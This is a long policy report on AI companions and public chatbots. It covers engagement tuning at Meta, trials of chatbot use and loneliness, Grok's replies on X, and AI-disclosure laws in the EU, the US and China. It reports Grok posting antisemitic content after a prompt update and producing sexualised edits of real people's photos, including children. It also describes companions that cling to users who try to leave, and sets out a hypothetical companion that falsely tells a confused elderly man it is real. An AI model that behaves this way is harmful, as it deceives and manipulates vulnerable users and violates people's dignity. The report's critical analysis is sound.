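In an April 2025 interview defending AI companions, Mark Zuckerberg said that the average American has fewer than three friends but wants about 15. That gap is a problem for many people, and also a large market for a company that earns money from attention.

The unprompted messages that Meta was testing in 2025 serve that market directly. They reach people who have already left, whereas a reply to a goodbye can delay someone for a minute or two. The sample message about film soundtracks is a friendly form of the curiosity tactic, and Meta's limits on follow-ups kept it fairly mild. But a company that judges these messages by how many people return will tend to find more effective ones.

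For a company that sells advertising, the content of a chat is valuable as well as its length. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Somebody who chats about hiking, for example, might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to target advertisements. Even so, a user who tells an AI companion about their day reveals plans, purchases and habits that they might never type into a search engine.

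*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that people were about 2.5 points more comfortable, on a 100-point scale, disclosing personal matters to a chatbot that sought a relationship than to one that avoided it. They were fairly comfortable with every version, scoring 68 on average. These incentives give Meta a reason to train its characters to prolong conversations, but they do not prove that it did.

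### Whether companions ease loneliness

An engaging companion could still be good for people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, mostly because people feel heard. In part of that research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Other studies have reported emotional support and fewer suicidal thoughts among some users. This relief matters to people with no one to call at night, and a ban on all companions would take it away.

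The evidence from longer trials is less encouraging. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a research chatbot and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All five versions used the same Llama model, with its internal activity adjusted directly to make it anything from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in a continuing relationship.

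At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to four points. But people who had the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having AI companions in the future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also study in addiction. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health.

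A moderately warm persona was the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. A company that tunes for engagement is therefore likely to end up with a persona that seems friendly and alarms nobody. If the company relied on ratings from people's first few chats, it would also overestimate how much they will like the persona later.

This is consistent with the finding that companions relieve loneliness. A chat may make someone less lonely that evening but no less lonely a month later. The participants were also a cross-section of British adults, and companions may do more for people who are very isolated.

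OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran another four-week trial, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports that the trial compared three modes (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) and three types of conversation (personal, impersonal and open-ended). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's account of the research, adds that participants received $100 and that the trial measured loneliness on a four-point scale.

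The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with others. This was not a randomised comparison, because participants chose how much to chat. The randomised comparisons gave smaller and more mixed results. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether they would have been less lonely without one.

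In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. These effects are small, and general well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew they were giving up AI, and more of the one-day group dropped out, which may have affected the result.

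Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so a persona designed to be a friend cannot explain the effect. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. Even a purely practical assistant may replace small conversations that keep people connected, and tuning it to be less clingy would not prevent that.

The longest of these studies of AI companions, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense or personal use tended to have lower well-being, mostly because they also spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured that time, chatbot use and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so people who had lost touch with friends might have felt worse and turned to a chatbot as a result. Nearly two-thirds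 of the original group did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

A much larger survey, published by Gallup in November 2026, has the same difficulty. It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had one too.

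The link between companion use and loneliness does not show whether companions make people lonelier. Suppose lonely teenagers score 8 out of 10 for loneliness and others score 4. Only the lonely ones try a companion, and it lowers their score to 7. A survey would then show companion users at 7 and everyone else at 4. The results would be the same if all the teenagers started at 4 and the companion raised its users' scores to 7.

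A third factor could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion users, found that more neurotic people were much lonelier, while session length had no significant direct link with loneliness. In Gallup's study, young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no friendships of any kind, and someone without friends may well turn to a chatbot. Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell which explanation was right.

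None of these loneliness studies compared a persona trained to prolong conversations with the same persona trained for something else, such as how users feel a month later. Companies are in the best position to make this comparison, because they already assign users at random to different versions of a chatbot. Chai could have measured the effect on loneliness by adding a few questions to its 30-day test, which had at least 10,000 people in each group.

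## 2025–2026: Grok's public replies on X

Companion chats are private, which is one reason outsiders know so little about them, but Grok's replies on X are public. Users know it is an AI, and Elon Musk's companies own both the bot and the network. Disclosure was not enough to prevent the account from causing harm.

### From a mention to a reply

Users have been able to tag Grok in posts and replies since March 2025, when heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* described the feature. According to X's help page, the model reads the question and the post it refers to, and can also search the web and public posts on X. X may also share the user's public profile, posts and interests with xAI to personalise the answer. The answer may therefore be tailored to the person who asked, although everybody in the thread can read it.

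*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. Over three months, Grok answered about 62% of requests. At that rate, it would have posted about 4.4 million replies that week, or more than 400 a minute. That would be about four times the rate of Microsoft's Tay.

Most replies get few views. The median was 44 in the sample that Bobek and colleagues collected in spring 2025, and half of the English replies that Mei and colleagues checked after 48 hours had 20 or fewer. But a reply beneath a popular post can reach many people who didn't ask for it, and Common Sense Media (2026) warned that Grok's output can go viral because the bot has its own account. Views also add up without viral replies. If half of those 4.4 million replies had at least 20 views each, people saw them at least 44 million times in a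 week.

### Asking Grok whether something is true

"Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In their 2026 preprint, *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues put the share for Grok at 17.8%, and Mei and colleagues at 21.7%. The estimates probably differ because each team distinguished differently between checking a claim and asking for information, which was the most common use in both the Bobek and Mei samples.

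Mei and colleagues found that fact-checking was more common deep in a thread, where people are often already arguing. They describe Grok as a "truth arbiter" when several users want it to settle a dispute, and as an "adversary" when it takes a position against one of them.

Some people may ask Grok to correct misinformation so that they can avoid a fight. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares 50 corrections made through Grok with 50 that people made themselves, on subjects such as vaccines and election denial. An openly artificial account may have an advantage in making corrections because people get little satisfaction from insulting it.

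The accuracy of the answers is harder to measure. Renault's team hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report from the latest version of the preprint that Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The difference is about three posts, so Grok-3 matched a fact-checker roughly as often as another fact-checker did. But the fact-checkers disagreed with one another about two times in five, so many of the posts were hard to call true or false, and agreement is a poor measure of accuracy.

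Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of the posts that used one of four common phrasings to ask Grok to check something. Among the questioned posts that received a clear verdict, Grok rated 51.4% true. This is mildly reassuring, because a bot that tended to agree with doubters would have called far more of the posts false. In a sample of Grok's verdicts, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of the "true" ones and 79.8% of the "false" ones, excluding claims it could not resolve. This is weaker support than a human check would be, because two models that search much the same web may share mistakes.

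Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. The lack of sources may be a worse fault than the errors, because it leaves readers with no quick way to find the errors. X's help page includes a warning that Grok may confidently give wrong answers and advice to verify them, but that page is separate from the threads where Grok replies.

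Grok is particularly weak on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes the bot's difficulties while AI-generated footage of fake strikes was spreading. Indicator says Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong, but strongly advises against trusting any single verdict on a fast-moving story.

### July 2025: the antisemitic posts

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software behind @grok. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update accidentally brought back old instructions that changed how the bot interpreted users' posts. The next day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reported that X deleted some of the posts several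 hours later. The update was live for 16 hours, as long as Microsoft's Tay lasted, before xAI paused the bot.

xAI's explanation changed during the week. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI wrote that it had now acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that Grok's posts had not been effectively filtered before. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, xAI apologised and blamed the update, which it had meant to make the bot sound more human. The update is the better explanation, because X had the same provocative users on 6 July.

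xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt. But Willison noticed that one of the instructions it blamed, which told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. The company copied prompts to its public page by hand. Anyone who had checked that page on 8 July would have read a different set of instructions from the one the bot was following.

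xAI had already promised better control over those instructions. In May 2025 it blamed an employee's unauthorised edit for replies that brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, then restricted who could change the prompt and began publishing it. Those measures did not prevent the July failure because the bad instructions came in through an update to another part of the software.

The posts continued to affect Grok's replies after they were deleted. xAI later explained, in a statement Willison quotes, that when users asked its new Grok 4 model for its surname, the model searched the internet, found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and repeated the name.

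### January 2026: altered photographs of real people

In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images with Grok, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and the account posted the results on X. Most of the people shown were women, and some were children.

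The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, according to Computer Weekly. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the material it examined, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

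X had some warning that people would use Grok in this way. Bobek and colleagues classed only 0.4% of requests in the spring 2025 sample as harassment, but one example was a request for Grok to make a person in a picture bald and obese. At that rate, there would have been about 28,000 harassing requests in the August week that Mei and colleagues counted. Giving everyone an image tool was likely to make such requests more common and more harmful.

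X first responded with a warning from its Safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. xAI then limited image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that this "simply made that generation profitable". By 15 January, X had told the British regulator Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

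Grok's developer, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, still blames "bad actors" and says it tightened protections promptly. The people who typed the requests deserve blame, and some may have committed crimes, but the company's model made the pictures and its account published them. Virginia's lawsuit also alleges that the published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean under age. If so, publishing the instructions exposed a bad rule, but no one fixed it in time.

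### Investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, a British law that requires networks to protect users from illegal content. It kept the case open after X announced its fix and was still issuing updates in October. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom acknowledges that the Act has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots, but these images appeared on a social network, which the Act clearly covers. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, the UK's privacy regulator also opened an investigation.

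The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also still open on 3 December 2026. That law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports and that none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a closely related system, so X had no right to leave it out. That must be correct for @grok at least, since it is an account on X that users summon from threads there. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the week she was writing.

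In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Both suits rely heavily on news reports, and no court has yet ruled on either suit. New Mexico then filed a case naming Musk personally, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports private lawsuits by people who allege that Grok made naked images from childhood photographs of them.

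### Whether public scrutiny is enough

Grok's defenders can point out that anyone can inspect and correct its public replies. In July, xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find problems quickly. Researchers could collect hundreds of thousands of exchanges without the company's help, and Indicator runs a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most fact-checking requests. Nobody outside Meta can collect or track its characters' private chats in this way.

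What happened after January supports this argument. Within weeks, X announced a block on such images from Grok's public account, but Virginia alleges that people could still make them in Grok's separate app and on its website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform. Forcing Grok to answer in private would therefore probably make it less safe.

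Public correction on X is slow. X's main tool for it is Community Notes. Volunteers write the notes, and X displays those that other volunteers rate helpful. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok to check. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after a user first asked Grok about the post, while Grok answered in about a minute. Volunteers also rarely correct replies, which include Grok's own answers. Of the 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok about, only one had a displayed note.

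Much of the harm to the people in the altered photographs came from other people seeing them. Replies pointing out that a picture was fake did little to help, because most viewers already knew. An AI label doesn't help either, and the EU's disclosure duties wouldn't, because the person shown may never have interacted with Grok. The right of publicity also fits poorly, since most of the people who requested the pictures were not selling anything.

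### Rules for an account that already discloses

A platform that runs such an account should have to get a second person's approval for every change that can affect the account's replies, including changes to code that inserts instructions. Staff should test each change on hostile threads before release. The platform should also publish the instructions automatically, as Willison recommended, so that the public version matches the one in use.

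An xAI employee can change Grok's replies with a line of text, which matters more when the bot answers questions about its owner, Elon Musk. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of public conversations with Grok, includes one in which a user asks why Musk is helping Turkey's government to silence the opposition. Grok answered that he wasn't doing so directly but that X had blocked 126 accounts after legal demands. That reply was fairly candid, but in February 2025 an xAI engineer had instructed the bot to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation.

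The account also needs limits on what it may do to people outside the conversation. It should never sexualise a picture of a real person at another user's request, whether or not that user pays. Letting people edit only photographs they posted themselves would not be enough, because anyone can download a stranger's picture and post it.

Finally, the operator should have to act quickly when the account causes serious harm. xAI took 16 hours to act in July. In January, X reported its block ten days after Ofcom first contacted it, and two weeks after the period AI Forensics studied. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which may help explain the delay. But even a small team can switch off one feature while it looks for the cause.

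Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, directs people to X's ordinary reporting tools if Grok posts something harmful there, so a woman would have to find and report each altered picture of herself. xAI can search everything its own account has posted, and once it has confirmed the first few pictures, it should have to find and delete the rest.

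## 2025–2026: Laws that require AI accounts to identify themselves

Most laws passed since 2025 require an AI to identify itself even in a friendly chat unrelated to sales or elections, unlike California's 2018 bot law. The EU has the broadest rule. American states have focused on companion chatbots, and China also regulates the relationships these chatbots build with their users.

### Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act

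The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies to both older and new systems.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, the disclosure duty applies when four conditions are met. There must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and the other party must be human.

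The rule applies only to AI systems, not to automatic replies that follow fixed rules, so it would not have covered most of the scripted social bots of the early 2010s. Interaction means a two-way exchange, but a single message and reply is enough, and the AI may start it. An account like Weibo's Comment Robert, which comments without being asked, would therefore be covered in Europe if it can also reply. A profile that only publishes posts probably would not be, though other parts of Article 50 cover some of its output. Providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

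The interaction is not direct when an employee uses AI to help write to customers. Facebook's M might have been exempt for this reason, since contractors checked its replies before sending them. The last condition excludes machines that exchange data only with each other.

The guidelines list "AI bots on social networks and media" and AI companions among the systems covered. This is helpful because Article 50(1) doesn't mention social networks, and a platform might otherwise have argued that its characters were entertainment.

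The exception for an AI whose nature is obvious is almost useless on a social network. The Commission says a provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public, including children, elderly people and people with cognitive disabilities, can reach the system. Its examples of systems that qualify are a coding assistant sold only to professional developers and the computer-controlled characters in a single-player game.

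### Which notices are enough

People must receive the information by their first interaction at the latest, in a form they will notice and understand. The Commission lists several kinds of notice that fail if a provider uses nothing else:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a watermark that only software can read
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general statement that a website uses AI
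- a technical description, such as "this system uses LLMs"

It recommends plain words, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", placed near the box where the user types. Icons may reinforce the words, so the sparkle that marked creators' AI doubles on Instagram would probably not be enough on its own.

One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. But the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary when people may become emotionally attached, as with AI companions, when users are vulnerable, and when the AI gives health or financial advice. It sets no interval for the reminders, so a provider has to choose one and justify it.

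The guidelines are firmer when someone asks what the system is or seems confused about it. Providers must then make the system disclose that it is an AI. This goes further than the proposal by Gausen and colleagues, which requires a model to disclose only when asked. For example, someone who writes "I'll bring my daughter to meet you on Friday" has plainly misunderstood without asking anything. A developer would have to train or filter for such messages, which is harder than recognising "are you human?"

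Providers of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, often cannot know in advance who an agent will interact with. In that case, they must build the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it might reasonably encounter a human. Agents must also name whoever they act for, so one that comments under travel posts for a hotel chain would have to name the chain. This is more useful to readers than the label "AI" because they learn whose interests the comment serves.

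The guidelines have limited legal force. On 20 July the Commission approved the content of a draft, which is a step short of formal adoption. The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes them as published and mentions no later adoption. Formal adoption would not make them binding anyway, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The duties to remind users and to answer their questions are in the guidelines but not in the Act, so a company could contest them in court. Its case on direct questions would be weak, because a system that has just told a user it is human has hardly "informed" that user that it is an AI.

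### Who escapes the European rule

Article 50 does not apply to networks that only carry other people's AI content, but the Digital Services Act still does. The Commission also encourages these networks to preserve labels and help users detect AI. Private individuals are exempt as deployers, but a hobbyist who builds a bot and releases it to the public could be a provider, even if the software is free and open-source.

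Researchers may leave out the disclosure if they developed the system and put it into service solely for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of a study on whether people can tell a talking AI from a human, which a label would ruin. A repeat of the Zurich experiment on Reddit might qualify too, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply. The Commission excludes real-world trials from a separate exemption for products still in development, but not from the research exemption. It should have excluded them from both, because forum users, unlike laboratory participants, have not agreed to take part. Police may also run undercover bots where a law authorises it.

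The most important gap is that EU law does not require developers of general-purpose models to build disclosure into them. Article 50 applies to finished systems, and the Commission only encourages model developers to build disclosure in. A start-up that rents a model and sells a companion based on it is the provider, so it has the duty to disclose. It also writes the persona instructions, which makes it the company best able to evade that duty. Gausen and colleagues propose "disclosure by design", which would protect users from such a start-up.

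### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would be several billion euros. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so an AI companion start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Commission's AI Office is responsible when a provider builds a system on its own model or when the system is part of a very large platform. Meta's characters and Grok meet both conditions. Oversight by the AI Office should help, because a small national regulator would struggle to test a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

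### New York, Maine and California

*Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

The law took effect in November 2025 and applies whether or not anyone is likely to be misled. It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters. A bot that answers strangers in public threads would rarely fit that description.

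Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law does not define when one interaction ends and another begins. If someone chats for two hours, has dinner and chats for two more, the operator has to guess whether the second chat counts as a new interaction. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

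Maine's law, also from 2025, is closer to consumer protection. If a business uses a chatbot in trade with consumers and a reasonable consumer could think it is human, the business must give clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. The law sets no schedule of reminders and has no special rules for minors. It treats a breach as an unfair trade practice, so the attorney general can sue, and buyers who have lost money generally can too. Unlike California's 2018 law, it does not require proof that the business intended to deceive anyone. It may not cover companion chatbots that sell nothing.

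The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, note that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what its maker intended, so it probably includes some general assistants.

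For adults, California requires a notice that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The law does not explain how to apply that test, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) advises companies to give the notice even if they think most people will realise they are talking to AI. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always give the notice, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The operator must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

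Unlike New York, California lets injured people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus legal fees. Users therefore have a remedy when the state is too busy to act, and a company with millions of users has a strong reason to be careful. But the claimant must show an actual injury, which may be difficult for someone who has only been deceived.

Neither state's companion law does much about covert accounts. California's applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available, so it probably doesn't cover someone who runs 30 fake commenters on Reddit.

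### What the states added in 2026

State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July.

Washington and Oregon enacted companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington requires hourly reminders for minors, and Oregon requires operators to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*). Washington also restricts manipulative techniques aimed at minors, such as a companion asking for gifts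 or purchases to keep the relationship going (IAPP, *A view from DC*). Injured people can sue in both states. In Washington, a court may triple their damages, up to $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

These rules deal with what a persona is tuned to achieve, which a label doesn't change. A user can know that a companion is an AI and still buy it a virtual gift because it seems hurt.

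California passed a second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), on 10 September 2026. It replaces the earlier duties towards known minors with much more detailed ones, mostly from 1 July 2027. Most importantly, operators can no longer avoid these duties by not knowing a user's age. They must either determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were minors. Phone operating systems will pass a user's age bracket to apps. On the web, draft regulations reject a user's own statement as proof of age and permit methods such as facial age estimation or official identification. Operators that admit children must also assess risks before release, undergo independent audits, and turn off the chatbot's lasting memory by default.

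New York went further in requiring chatbots to be honest. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that a law signed on 28 October bars companion chatbots from suggesting to anyone under 18 that the chatbots are real people with emotions or an actual relationship with the child. It also bans flattery and messages that encourage secrecy. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

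The ban on claiming to be human prohibits the lie itself, whereas New York's earlier law only requires a notice that the chatbot may then contradict. Some of the newer law's other terms are much vaguer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. "Well done, that's a great essay" could be encouragement or flattery, and a cautious company may make its chatbot cold. The ban on claiming to be human is clearer, and there is no good reason to limit it to children.

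The main laws in force in December 2026 compare as follows.

| Law | Who must comply | When the user must learn that it is an AI | Duties towards minors | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Providers of nearly all AI that converses with people | By the first interaction; in the Commission's reading, also when a user asks or is confused | Notices that children can understand, and probably reminders | National authorities or the AI Office; anyone may complain |
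| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | At the start, once a day at most, then every three hours | Same notices as adults; a separate law from January 2027 | Attorney general |
| Maine's chatbot law | Businesses that use chatbots in trade with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could be misled | No special duties | Attorney general, and in general buyers with losses |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | If a reasonable person would be misled | Disclosure, a reminder every three hours and limits on sexual material, for known minors | Anyone it has injured |
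| China's interim measures | Providers of services with continuing emotional interaction | During use, with pop-ups if the user seems dependent; a reminder about time every two hours | No virtual relatives or partners; parental consent under 14 for other services | Government agencies |

### The federal government and the states

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By 8 April 2026 the task force had not sued any state, and Congress had passed no law to override the states, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

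Companion laws are also difficult to target because the order exempted child-safety rules from the federal override it asked Congress to consider, and most of these laws are partly about children. Congress could also add its own rules, since some federal bills contain chatbot restrictions. In October, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and New York's governor signed the new ban despite Trump's warnings to states.

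### China's rules on human-like AI

In April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued interim measures on human-like interactive AI, which took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants if these involve no such interaction. They may also exclude Comment Robert, because it mostly leaves single comments under strangers' posts.

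Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this in a pop-up or something equally prominent. Latham & Watkins' summary describes another reminder, after every two hours of continuous use, as a measure for dependent users. But City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm's complete Japanese translation, lists it as a separate rule for all users. This reminder is about time spent, so it doesn't have to repeat that the user is dealing with an AI.

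The measures also restrict how a service treats its users. A provider may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. It may not make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. This rule would forbid the clinging replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in five popular companion apps, and probably also the curiosity trick.

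China bans virtual relatives and partners for minors, so offering them a persona like Meta's "Big sis Billie" would be illegal there even if it never flirted and always disclosed that it was an AI. Providers must also warn elderly users prominently about risks, while none of the American companion laws described here singles out elderly users.

Before launch, a provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator. It must do so again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The main threat to a provider is that its service can be shut down, because the fines are small. They run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers.

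*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, contrasts a draft of these measures with the New York and California laws of 2025. In this account, American law leaves the relationship to the user and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the relationship itself. The contrast was fair for 2025, but newer laws in Washington, Oregon and New York also regulate the relationship, at least for minors.

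China's approach has a drawback that the American laws avoid. The same article that forbids manipulation also forbids content that offends "socialist core values" or endangers the nation's honour. Providers must monitor emotional conversations for signs of dependence, so they will hold very private records in a country where the authorities police political speech. Other governments could copy the rule about letting people leave without copying the rest.

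A separate Chinese draft covers "digital humans" (artificial presenters and characters). It would require a person's explicit consent before anyone uses their likeness or voice to make one, according to China Daily's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*. Public consultation ended on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*.

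### A small "AI" tag and a confused user

Suppose a company sells a companion called Rosa for $10 a month inside a messaging app. The only notice that Rosa is an AI is the letters "AI" in small grey type under her name. After 40 minutes, a 78-year-old man with memory problems writes that he gets muddled these days and asks whether she is real. Rosa answers, "Of course I'm real, silly", and suggests lunch. Thongbue Wongbandue had much the same conversation with Billie.

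In the EU, the company probably broke the rule before the man asked anything. An easily overlooked tag is not a clear notice, and the company had to take elderly users into account. The answer he got was a second, more obvious failure, because he had asked what Rosa was and had just mentioned his confusion. The company could be fined, and the man's family could complain.

In New York, the tag probably fails because it does not state that the user is not communicating with a human. If the company had shown that statement when the chat opened, it would have met the notice rule, and the next reminder would have come more than two hours after the lie. Section 1702 does not regulate how the companion answers questions.

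In Maine, the subscription counts as trade with a consumer, so the company had to give clear notice if Rosa could mislead a reasonable consumer. The small tag is unlikely to count as clear notice. In California, the company would argue that a reasonable person would have seen the tag and understood it. The man's lawyer would reply that a reasonable person would believe a direct answer over a tag of two grey letters. The lawyer has the better argument, but the result is uncertain because the statute's standard is what a reasonable person would think, not a confused one. The EU's test is more favorable to him because it lowers what is expected of users when the likely audience includes elderly people. California's 2018 bot law might also apply if Rosa lied to keep him paying.

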